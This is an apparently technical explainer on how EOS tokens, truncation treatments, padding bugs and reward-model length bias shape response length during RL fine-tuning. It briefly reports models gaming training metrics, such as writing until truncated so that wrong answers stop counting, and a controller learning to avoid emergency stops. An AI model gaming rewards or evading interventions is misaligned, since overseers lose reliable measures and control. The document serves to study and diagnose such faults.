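# End-of-sequence tokens and response-length incentives in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

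## How a response becomes a reinforcement learning episode

Language models write text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model ends its response by producing a special one, the end-of-sequence token (EOS). Once a model has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training program changes the model so that responses with high rewards become more probable. This training also changes the probability of EOS, so it can lengthen or shorten a model's answers. Sometimes developers intend this, as when they subtract a little reward for every token, but it can also result from a detail of the scoring or the arithmetic that they chose for other reasons. Judging whether the resulting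 habit of stopping early or late amounts to a preference requires knowing how the habit came about.

### Tokens and stopping

At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that has more than a hundred thousand entries in many current models. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token is also in the vocabulary, so the model assigns it a probability at every step, and the response ends when the sampling program draws it.

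The stop probability is the probability the model gives to EOS as its next token, given the text so far. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), an audit of commercial language model services, describes each step as a fork where the response either gains another token or ends. Without an outside limit, the response continues until the model samples EOS. *Multi-Drafter Speculative Decoding with Alignment Feedback* (2026) defines the length of a response as the smallest t for which token t is EOS. Length is therefore random, and the same model can answer the same prompt in 80 tokens on one draw and 300 on the next.

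Many models have more than one token that ends a response. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ones that several open model families declare. The base version of Qwen3 stops at an end-of-text token (ID 151643), and the version tuned for conversation also stops at an end-of-turn token (ID 151645). The conversational versions of Llama 3.2 have three such tokens. Where all of a model's stop tokens end the response, Yang and colleagues suggest treating them as a single action, STOP, whose probability is the sum of theirs. "EOS" can stand for that combined action.

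### The token-level decision process

Reinforcement learning theory models problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state and receives a new state and a reward from the environment. An episode is one run from a starting state to a final one. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) define this process for text. The state is the prompt together with all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old text with the new token added to the end. Every token earns a reward of zero except EOS, which earns the score of the whole response. After EOS, the process stays in an absorbing state and earns no further reward.

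Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" with three tokens: "56", a full stop, and EOS. The first action is "56", with the prompt as its state and a reward of zero. The full stop also earns zero. The third action, EOS, earns 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer.

The policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here it is the language model itself, and because the transitions are deterministic, all the randomness in an episode comes from it. Stopping is an action of this policy, with a probability that training can raise or lower like any other. A game of chess ends when the rules say so, whereas this episode ends when the policy's own output ends it. (A maximum length can also cut a response off. *Hista and Numca* (2026) counts that as a second kind of terminal state, and Han and Hu rely on such a limit to guarantee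 that every response finishes.)

Other areas of reinforcement learning commonly discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ for each step of delay. Discounting alone would favor shorter responses. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer that ends at token 100 is worth 0.37 at the first token, and one that ends at token 400 is worth 0.018. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that virtually all implementations for language models set γ to 1, since the reward judges the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to mark down its earlier tokens. Many programs, Lambert adds, treat the complete response as one action with one reward. This is consistent with treating each token as an action, because the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the last factor in that product is the stop probability at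 the point where the response ended.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on human judgments. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the usual three stages in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. Developers first train the language model on human demonstrations. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. The standard assumption is that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving its token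 probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, which helps keep it from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one; for code, it can run tests. The check is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers and usually indicates only whether the answer is right or wrong. Shen and colleagues credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with showing how much such rewards can improve mathematical reasoning.

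### From a reward to an update

Training aims to raise the average reward, but the program cannot enumerate every possible response. The policy gradient method uses samples instead, relying on the calculus identity that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average, over sampled responses, of reward × ∇ log π(response), where π is the probability under the current model and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The program therefore samples some responses and, for each token in them (including EOS), adjusts the parameters in the direction that makes the token more probable, in proportion to the reward.

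If every reward lies between 5 and 6, training on the raw rewards pushes up the probability of everything the model sampled, and noise obscures the difference between a 5 and a 6. Training programs therefore subtract a baseline, which is roughly the expected reward. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better an action or response did than expected. Training makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Formally, the advantage of a token is the average final reward after choosing that token, minus the average final reward from the same text before the choice.

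Proximal policy optimization (PPO) allows several updates from one batch of samples. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that produced the batch, so PPO computes the ratio between each token's new and old probability and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if the old model gave EOS a probability of 0.10 and EOS has a positive advantage, PPO removes the incentive to raise that probability above 0.12. On seven simulated robot tasks, the method averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO also trains a value model, which predicts the reward still to come from a partial response. This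 gives each token its own baseline, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage. Suppose one answer in a group of four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token of the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each token of the wrong ones gets about −0.58. The EOS token at the end of the right answer also gets 1.73, whether or not stopping there helped make the answer right.

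### Two sources of length change

A reward-based length incentive is a pressure on length that arises because longer or shorter responses receive more reward. An update bias is a pressure on length that comes from how the training program computes the update, even though the reward does not depend on length. The two need different repairs. Changing the reward will not reliably fix a faulty update, and a flawless update will optimize a badly designed reward more efficiently than a faulty one would.

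Recommender systems provide a clear case of a reward-based incentive. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to produce a path of films or books that leads a user step by step towards a target item. The model writes each item as four tokens and ends the path with EOS. They trained it separately with three different rewards, allowing at most ten items per path. Each time, within a few hundred updates, the paths grew to nearly the maximum length and became almost identical for all users. Hou and colleagues then split each path's reward into the amount contributed by each additional item. The average contribution was positive at every position, so adding an item raised the reward on average, whatever the item was.

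Longer paths earned more reward, so the reward itself encouraged length. The researchers instead attribute the problem to a deficiency in the gradient estimate, because the model learned to extend paths before it learned to choose good items. This is partly right, since the early gains from length crowded out the search for quality. But their fix changed the reward. They subtracted the average contribution from each item's reward, so that an extra item of ordinary quality gained nothing, and the resulting paths were better and of more reasonable length.

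In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) report an update bias. They used PPO to train a model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a rule-based verifier. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward is an unlikely cause, because the verifier checks the final answer and longer reasoning tends to accompany better performance on such problems, which should if anything favour longer responses. More direct evidence of the bias comes from their plot of advantages against token position, where the values are too high for early tokens. They traced the error to the value model, which they had initialised from the reward model and which undervalued unfinished text.

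A verifiable reward can create a length incentive even if the checker ignores length. If long responses are correct more often, they receive more reward on average. The incentive depends on how reward and length vary together in the responses the model produces.

### A one-parameter model of stopping

A very simple model makes these pressures possible to calculate. Suppose EOS has the same probability p at every step, regardless of the text, and suppose there is no maximum length. To get a response of n tokens, counting EOS, the sampler must draw something other than EOS n − 1 times and then draw EOS once. The probability of length n is therefore

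(1 − p)^(n − 1) × p.

If the model emits the end-of-sequence token with probability p at every step, a response reaches step t with probability (1 − p)^(t − 1). Summing these probabilities over all t gives the mean length, 1/p. With p = 0.01, the average response has 100 tokens.

Gradient training does not adjust p itself. It adjusts a logit, θ = log(p / (1 − p)), which can be any real number and which rises when p rises. The log-likelihood of a response of n tokens is

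(n − 1) log(1 − p) + log p.

When θ increases, log p grows at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is therefore

(1 − p) − (n − 1)p = 1 − np.

Per unit of advantage, a response of n tokens contributes 1 − np to the gradient for the stop logit. Its EOS token contributes 1 − p, and each of the other n − 1 tokens contributes −p because the response could have ended at that step but didn't. The table gives values for p = 0.01. Its last two columns show the mean length, initially 100 tokens, after one update that changes the logit by 0.1 × advantage × (1 − np).

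| Length of the response | 1 − np | New mean length if its advantage is +1 | New mean length if its advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 91.5 | 109.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | −3 | 134.6 | 74.3 |

A response with a positive advantage moves the average length of future responses toward its own length, and a negative advantage moves it away. A response of exactly average length leaves the stop probability unchanged, whatever its advantage.

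Under the plain policy gradient, giving every response the same advantage exerts no average pressure on length. The mean of n is 1/p, so the mean of 1 − np is 1 − p × (1/p) = 0. Many weak upward pushes on the logit cancel fewer strong downward ones. At p = 0.01, about 63% of responses have fewer than 100 tokens, and each pushes the logit up by at most 0.99. About 37% have more than 100 tokens, and there is no limit to how far one of these can push it down.

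The result does not depend on this toy model. In any state, the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Shen and colleagues show that the average of ∇ log π over those tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is therefore zero. Han and Hu use the same fact to justify subtracting a baseline.

This holds only on average, and a single batch can still push length up or down. The three responses in the table have a mean length of 170, and with equal advantages their average push is −0.7, towards longer responses. The push from one response has a standard deviation of about 1, so the average over 64 responses will typically differ from zero by about 0.12, in a random direction. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, removes this noise when all the rewards are equal, because every advantage is then zero.

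When the reward R varies, the expected push on the stop logit is the average of R × (1 − np), which equals −p times the covariance between reward and length. This defines the first of the two sources of length change precisely within the model. If longer responses tend to get higher rewards, the covariance is positive and p falls. If reward and length are unrelated, any systematic movement in p must come from the update. Hou and colleagues analyse the same model with a maximum length added, assuming each further step has a positive average reward. They prove that p then falls steadily towards zero, eventually at least as fast as a constant divided by training time, and that the expected length approaches the maximum.

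The cancellation also assumes that the responses come from the model under training and that the program adds up the contributions of all their tokens without altering any. In practice, systems often sample from a slightly outdated copy of the model, or from separate software that computes slightly different probabilities. They correct for the mismatch with importance ratios, then clip those ratios for stability. Han and Hu show that once the ratios are clipped, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. Dividing each response's contribution by its length also breaks the cancellation.

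The model's largest omission is that it ignores how the stop probability depends on the text. A constant p makes one token the most probable length, which is unrealistic for a system that answers questions. Real stop probabilities are tiny in the middle of a sentence and can be high after a finished answer. Yang and colleagues measured them at the last position of each response while training a small Qwen3 model to imitate a larger one. Early in training, the small model assigned its end-of-text token a probability of roughly 0.8 at those positions. The probability later fell almost to zero, and the responses grew towards the length limit.

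The formula extends to stop probabilities that vary from step to step. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the stop probabilities at successive steps of a response, and all the stop logits are raised by the same small amount, the derivative becomes 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ), which still averages to zero. But length alone no longer determines the derivative, because a long response may pass very few points where stopping was likely. Suppose the stop probability in a 400-token proof is 0.0001 until the last step and 0.8 there. The sum is about 0.84, so with a positive advantage this response makes stopping slightly more probable, whereas the constant-p model gave a derivative of −3. A response that reaches its answer early, passes ten places where the stop probability is 0.3 and ends at the eleventh has a sum of at least 3.3, so reinforcing it makes stopping considerably less probable.

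A real network also has no single stop logit to raise or lower. The same weights set the probabilities of EOS and every other token in every context. Only measurement can show how much an update after one finished proof changes the probability of EOS at the end of a joke or a recipe.

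## Deciding when the episode ends

In theory, an episode ends at the EOS token. A training program has to apply the same endpoint in several places: the sampler that generates the text, the scorer that computes the reward, the mask that selects which tokens enter the update, and the length limit. If the endpoints differ, training changes the probability of stopping in unintended ways.

### EOS as an absorbing state

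Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, write the usual rule for ending an episode as a wrapper around the model. The next token follows the model's probabilities unless the latest token is EOS, in which case the next token is EOS with probability 1. The extra EOS tokens leave the response's log-probability unchanged because each one adds log 1 = 0.

The network itself computes next-token probabilities after EOS as it does after any other token, and some programs go on sampling. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of code that OpenAI released in 2019, describes a sampler that drew exactly 24 tokens per response and ignored EOS. The program then replaced everything after the first full stop from token 16 onwards with padding. A response with no full stop between tokens 16 and 24 got a fixed score of −1. In that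 program a full stop ended the episode and EOS had no special role, so the incentive to finish in time was an incentive to produce a full stop.

OpenAI's later project on summarizing Reddit posts moved the end of the episode to the EOS token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt that pipeline with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their program samples 53 tokens for each summary, then replaces any after the first EOS with padding. Sampling these extra tokens doesn't harm training as long as the mask excludes them.

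### Reading the score

A reward model built from a language model outputs a number at every token, and the program has to choose which one to use as the score. Huang and colleagues use the number at EOS. They also train the reward model only on its output there, so its outputs at other positions have no defined meaning. For every policy and reward model they trained, the outputs before EOS were almost always negative. For a summary that ended "leave me alone?", the outputs at the last four ordinary tokens were −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24, and the output at EOS was 0.65. Reading the score three tokens too early would lower this summary's score by 4.58 points.

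The program finds the right position by locating the first padding token and stepping back by one. Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. According to the 2023 reconstruction, OpenAI's summarization code reads the score at the token before EOS, so two accounts of the same code differ by one position.

In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists a related bug that lets training run while the model learns the wrong thing. The program stores a batch of responses as a rectangular table, with padding at the end of the shorter rows, and writes the reward into the last column instead of at each response's last real token. If the program also ignores everything after EOS, only responses that fill the whole row receive their reward. When scores are positive, this gives the model an incentive to match the length of the longest response in the batch.

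### The EOS trick

A response that reaches the length limit without EOS has no valid score. Huang and colleagues replace its score with a constant, −1, which they call the EOS trick. They suspect that OpenAI did this too, because summaries from OpenAI's released model always had fewer than 48 tokens and ended in EOS. Their own trained models also always learned to end with EOS, whereas the untrained base model kept writing.

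In the constant-p model, a response passes T tokens without EOS with probability (1 − p)^T, so a one-point penalty for a missing EOS pushes the stop logit up by T × p × (1 − p)^T on average. With T = 53, the push is 0.31 when the mean length without the limit would be 100 tokens, 0.17 when it would be 20, and 0.02 when it would be 10. The push becomes small once nearly all responses finish in time, so the penalty trains a model to end before the limit but gives it little incentive to shorten its responses further.

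The choice of constant matters because a replacement score of −1 can reward failing to stop when the model is weak or when every answer to a prompt scores badly. Huang and colleagues shift their reward model's scores so that human-written summaries average zero, which puts −1 only one point below a typical human summary. In two sample comparisons, the summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning scored −3.42 and −3.99. If those summaries had run on to the length limit, replacing their scores with −1 would have raised them. The problem disappears as the model improves. After PPO, the summaries of the same two posts scored 2.87 and 1.33.

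TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, now does something slightly different under the same name. According to the *PPO Trainer* documentation, `missing_eos_penalty` subtracts a fixed amount from the score of a response without EOS instead of replacing the score. Subtraction keeps bad unfinished text below bad finished text if the original score is meaningful, but that score comes from a position the reward model was not trained to score. In the "leave me alone?" example, a response cut off just before EOS would get 0.24 − 1 = −0.76, and one cut off a token earlier would get −2.83. These erratic scores happen to penalize truncation, but another reward model's may not.

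The documentation recommends the penalty, but both the penalty and the stop token default to None, so the trainer uses neither unless the user changes these settings. In Hugging Face's benchmark run, which used a penalty of 1.0, a language model judge preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written references 64.7% of the time, up from 33.0% before PPO. This comparison measures PPO as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

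TRL also accepts only one stop token. If a conversational model ends its turn with a different token, TRL treats its finished answers as unfinished and applies the penalty to them.

### Padding with the end-of-sequence token

Many base models have no padding token, so developers often pad with EOS. Excluding padding from the loss then also excludes the real EOS at the end of each answer. In the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, a model trained this way never learns to end a summary, and Huang and colleagues report that it often keeps writing without stopping. They advise against padding with EOS and add a separate padding token instead.

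Training on an ordinary token raises that token's probability and lowers the probability of every other token in the vocabulary, including EOS. Normally, training on the EOS at the end of each example counteracts this by raising the probability of EOS. If that token is masked, each ordinary token still slightly lowers the probability of EOS, and nothing in the loss raises it.

A similar mistake is possible during reinforcement learning. Lambert calls mishandled stop tokens a common silent error and asks only that programs consistently include EOS in the loss or consistently exclude it. But consistent exclusion can make responses longer even when nothing rewards length. In the constant-p model, if every response has an advantage of +1, the pushes from EOS and the other tokens cancel on average. Without the EOS term, the average push is −(1 − p), so responses get longer. Advantages that average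 zero remove this drift in the constant-p model. In a real network, though, training would still adjust the probability of stopping at a given point using only the responses that continued past it.

Developers can also use a mask to shorten responses. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to shorten the models' reasoning by training on truncated versions of overlong samples. Training on every token of these samples made the reasoning longer instead. The developers suspected that the samples also taught the model phrases that tend to open further reasoning, such as "Alternatively", so they masked everything except two tokens, the one that closes the reasoning and EOS. They kept the text of the answer between the two so that the model would not learn to emit EOS as soon as it finished reasoning.

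### Termination and truncation

Every training run also sets a maximum response length. A response that ends because the model produced EOS is said to terminate, while one cut off at the limit is truncated. Earlier reinforcement learning researchers had the same problem with robots, which they usually reset after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the right way to treat such an ending depends on whether the limit is part of the task.

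If the time limit is part of the task, the agent's input should include the time remaining. One example in "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" has two states. The agent can wait in the first for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, but every further step in the second state gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, and an agent without information about time cannot learn it. When given the remaining time, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance.

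A fall at step 300 is useless if the goal is to keep hopping. When the limit is only a convenience of training, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means adding the predicted value of the last state to the reward already collected. The learning target for a step with reward r is

- r, if the task itself ended there;
- r + γ × (predicted value of the next state), in every other case, including a time limit.

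Hopper, trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps. Software for other kinds of reinforcement learning now explicitly distinguishes termination from truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of GPU routines for computing returns and advantages, uses a next-state value of zero after termination and a value supplied by the caller after truncation. Confusing the two can create an incentive that isn't in the reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a controller learned to avoid emergency stops at the expense of its task, even with the added reward fixed at zero, because the program recorded each stop as a termination.

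Unlike Hopper, a language model has the whole text so far as its state, so in principle it can tell how many tokens it has used. Pardo and colleagues note that knowing the elapsed time is enough if the limit never changes. However, many reasoning models train with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and then with larger ones, so habits learned under the first limit are out of date under the next. LCPO, a method in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), writes a target length into the prompt, which is similar to including the time in a robot's observations.

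Whether the length limit is part of the task depends on deployment. A truncated answer is a failure if users will face the same cap, but if the cap exists to save memory during training and users will get four times as much room, treating truncation as failure optimizes the wrong objective. Training code rarely makes this distinction. In the PPO code from Lambert's lecture, the last generated token ends the episode whether or not it is EOS, and the value after it is zero in both cases.

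### Four treatments of a truncated response

Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens and the program samples ten answers to a mathematics problem. Eight finish, four of them right and four wrong. Two are truncated, one that would have reached the right answer at token 1,300 and one that is repeating itself. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

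The program could score the two truncated responses as wrong, give them a fixed penalty of −1, leave them out of the update, or score them with a value model's predictions, say 0.8 for the promising one and 0.1 for the repetitive one. Leaving them out has two versions, one that still counts their zeros in the group's average and one that doesn't. The last column shows the average push on the stop logit in the constant-p model, assuming that p = 0.0016, at which a fifth of responses exceed 1,000 tokens, and that right and wrong finished answers are equally long.

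| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Truncated, promising | Truncated, repetitive | Push on stop logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.16 |
| Fixed penalty of −1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.48 |
| Left out, zeros counted in the average | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Left out, average over finished only | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credited with predicted value | +0.51 | −0.49 | +0.31 | −0.39 | +0.02 |

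Scoring truncation as wrong pushes the model to stop earlier, even though length and correctness are unrelated among the finished answers. The penalty triples this pressure and makes a wrong answer score far better than an unfinished one, which encourages guessing. Only the predicted value distinguishes the promising response from the repetitive one. It is also the only treatment that depends on a value model, which GRPO lacks, and Yuan and colleagues found that value models can be badly wrong about unfinished text. The language-model experiments below all use one of the other treatments.

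### What the treatments did in practice

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest account of scoring truncated responses as wrong. The expected reward is then the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. In the example above that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a model can raise it by finishing more often without getting better at mathematics. This happened first when the Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. At the start of training, about 40% of responses were truncated. Over the first 100 steps, total accuracy rose, mainly because truncation fell sharply. Accuracy among finished responses dropped during those steps and began to improve only later.

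The team then tried both ways of excluding truncated responses. When they averaged over finished responses only, accuracy among finished responses rose, but so did the share truncated, and total accuracy fell. They regard this as a form of reward hacking. A wrong answer lowers the average accuracy of finished responses and an unfinished one does not, so on a hard problem the model does better on that measure by writing until it is cut off. Keeping the zeros for truncated responses in the average gave results in between, which is consistent with the small positive push in the table.

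When the team tested the models with room for 32,000 tokens, all three treatments reached the same accuracy. Scoring truncated answers as wrong produced much shorter answers. After this first stage, their average length under the larger limit had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Length and accuracy both rose again when training continued with a higher limit. By Pardo and colleagues' argument, scoring truncation as wrong was a mistake, since the 8,000-token limit applied only during training. Here the mistake seems to have done little harm, and it saved computation.

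Other teams got more from leaving truncated responses out. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this overlong filtering. Their objection to punishing truncation is that it penalizes sound reasoning for being long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. Adding the filter to plain GRPO raised their score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. They also introduced a gentler penalty for long responses, called soft overlong punishment. With a hard limit of 20,480 tokens, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 and then grows linearly:

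penalty = (16,384 − length) / 4,096.

A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, and one that reaches the limit loses a full point. Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a right answer of 18,432 tokens still earns 0.5. Adding this penalty after another change raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. Yu and colleagues added their techniques one at a time in a fixed order, so these gains might differ in another order. (*DAPO* also changes how the program averages over tokens, a separate influence on length.)

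Whether filtering helps seems to depend on which responses the limit cuts off. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found substantial benefits with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 the filter did little for accuracy and made responses longer. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) similarly found that filtering helped under short limits, while at 32,000 training without it gave better and more concise results. A short limit interrupts a lot of good reasoning, and penalizing that reasoning mostly adds noise to training. Under a generous limit, more of the truncated responses are stuck in loops, and filtering removes the penalty that would discourage them. Not every result fits this pattern, since the Skywork team found no gain in accuracy at 8,000 and *DAPO* found one at about 20,000. The teams started from different models, which probably ran long for different reasons.

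The same choice arises in programs that stop responses early to save computation. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that truncation is safe only if the learning signal does not depend on how the response ends. A verifiable reward for a final answer does not meet this condition.

### Training at a fixed length

Mittal and colleagues tested what happens when EOS no longer ends the episode. In their fixed-length runs, the model always wrote the full number of tokens (2,048 for the smaller models), and the program computed probabilities over all of them, including those after EOS. For evaluation, they still cut the text at the first EOS. They compared these runs with ordinary variable-length training, rewarding either correctness on mathematics problems or the log-probability of the response under the original model.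 The second reward tests whether reinforcement learning merely makes a model more confident in what it already tends to write.

Rewarding a model with the summed log-probability of its output gives it a strong incentive to stop early. Every token adds a number that is zero or negative, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each score higher (−6.9) than a hundred with a probability of 0.9 each (−10.5). If EOS is absorbing, stopping avoids all further negative terms. If the episode has a fixed length of 2,048 tokens, the sum always includes all 2,048.

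For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the accuracies on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, were as follows. The model scored 58.3% before training.

| Reward | Variable length, end of training | Fixed length, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 19.6% | 60.0% |
| Correctness | 66.9% | 65.8% |

With log-probability as the reward and variable-length responses, accuracy reached 63.5% at the best checkpoint and then collapsed. In similar runs with a larger model, responses shortened and the training reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The optimizer was working properly, so the length incentive came from the reward, not from a bias in the update. It existed only because the code let the model avoid further penalties by producing EOS. A correctness reward has no such penalty, and with it, changing how the episode ended made a difference of about one point. Fixed-length training is therefore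 a useful diagnostic, but Mittal and colleagues do not recommend it for general use, since a language model normally has to produce texts of different lengths.

### Signs of a badly defined ending in the logs

Average length and average reward can both look normal while responses are ending incorrectly, so the quantities below are more informative. The Skywork team's "clip ratio" is the share of responses that were truncated. It is not the same as the "clip fraction" in PPO logs, which is the share of tokens whose updates PPO's clipping affected.

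| Logged pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Few responses end in the stop token, though the sampled texts look complete | Wrong stop-token ID |
| Texts reach a natural end and then continue | EOS masked as padding, often in the supervised stage |
| Total accuracy rises while accuracy among finished responses falls | The model is learning to beat the limit |
| Accuracy among finished responses rises along with the share truncated | Truncated responses cost too little |
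| Most truncated responses repeat themselves | The filter may be hiding loops, and a higher limit will not cure them |
| Reward rises while length and held-out accuracy fall | The reward pays for stopping |

TRL logs the number of EOS tokens generated, which Hugging Face suggests as an indicator of how many responses are complete. This count is rough because a sampler that continues past EOS can produce several in one response. Counting responses that contain at least one stop token before the length limit avoids the problem. *Tricks or Traps?* measured how many overlong responses were loops, meaning repetitive responses that could not end normally. In models already tuned to follow instructions, that share grew as training went on.

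Two checks need no training. The first is to print a few responses token by token, with the mask and reward beside each token, to reveal a misplaced score or a missing EOS. The second is to measure the probability the model assigns to EOS at the end of some finished answers, before and after the supervised stage, to see whether it has learned to stop there before reinforcement learning begins.

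## Checking the reward model for length bias

Responses tend to grow during training when longer responses earn higher rewards. When a reward model supplies the reward, this relationship depends on what the model learned from preference comparisons. Reward models trained on ordinary preference data tend to score longer responses higher. Several recent reward models, whose developers tried to prevent this, instead score padded answers too low. An auditor therefore needs to know both the direction and the size of the length effect.

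### How comparisons produce a length bonus

In preference data, the chosen response is more often the longer one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that it was longer in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest difference in length, too small for length alone to predict which response was chosen.

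Even a modest tilt gives the reward model something to learn. Suppose the only information it had about a pair was which response was longer, and it gave the longer one a bonus of g points. If the longer response wins a share q of the pairs, the training loss is

−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g).

This is smallest when σ(g) = q, so the best bonus is g = log(q / (1 − q)). For the three datasets, that bonus is 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 points. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the bonus more precise.

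A real reward model can also use the text, but length is easier to learn than quality. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, which means the reward model had learned little from them. In most pairs with a large positive gap, the chosen response was the longer one. When the gap was large and negative, meaning the reward model was confidently wrong, the chosen response was usually the shorter one.

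The dataset with the weakest preference for longer responses, at 55.7%, produced the reward model whose scores followed length most closely, with a correlation of 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. That reward model agreed with the human choices only 61.5% of the time. It may have learned little besides length, so that even a small length bonus accounted for much of the variation in its scores.

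Reinforcement learning then magnifies the effect of the bonus. If training fully optimizes the objective with the KL penalty coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, an extra 0.1 points makes a response about 12 times as probable relative to its alternatives.

### Four measures and their errors

The quickest check is to score many responses to many prompts and correlate score with length. The covariance behind this pooled correlation has two parts:

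Cov(score, length) = average covariance within each prompt + covariance between the prompts' average scores and average lengths.

An auditor can't use the second part to predict which responses training will favor. The comparison loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the loss. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that such shifts don't change the optimal policy either. GRPO, for example, removes them when it subtracts the group's average reward.

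Suppose a reward model gives a 10-token answer to a factual question a score of 1 and a 20-token answer a score of 0. For an essay request, it gives a 300-token response a score of 4 and a 400-token response a score of 3. The shorter response scores higher for each prompt, but the correlation between length and score across all four responses is 0.88.

Correlating score and length among responses to a single prompt, then averaging over prompts, avoids this error. It is also closest to the covariance that changes the stop probability. But the correlation can reflect quality rather than bias, because a longer response may score higher for including a step that a shorter one omits. Conversely, if a weak model's longest samples are mostly rambling, their low quality can hide a length bonus. The result therefore depends on which model wrote the responses, so an auditor should sample them from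 the model about to be trained.

A third approach compares responses of similar quality but different length. In mathematics, an auditor can hold correctness fixed by checking how often a concise right answer and a padded version of it each outscore a wrong answer. This test can still mislead, because padding makes an answer harder to read and a lower score for it may be reasonable. A version that takes less work uses existing human comparisons and measures the reward model's accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won. A gap between the two accuracies suggests a length bias, but it could also arise without one if longer winners tend to be better than their rivals by a wider margin and are therefore easier to identify.

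The fourth measure compares a response's reward before and after an edit meant to change only its length. Usually another language model does the editing, and it may also fix typos or change the tone. *RATE* (2024) accounts for this by rewriting twice. If the first rewrite makes an answer longer, the second makes that version shorter again, and *RATE* compares the rewards of the two rewrites, since both contain the kinds of incidental changes the editing model makes. On two datasets, using two rewrites instead of one changed the estimated effect of length.

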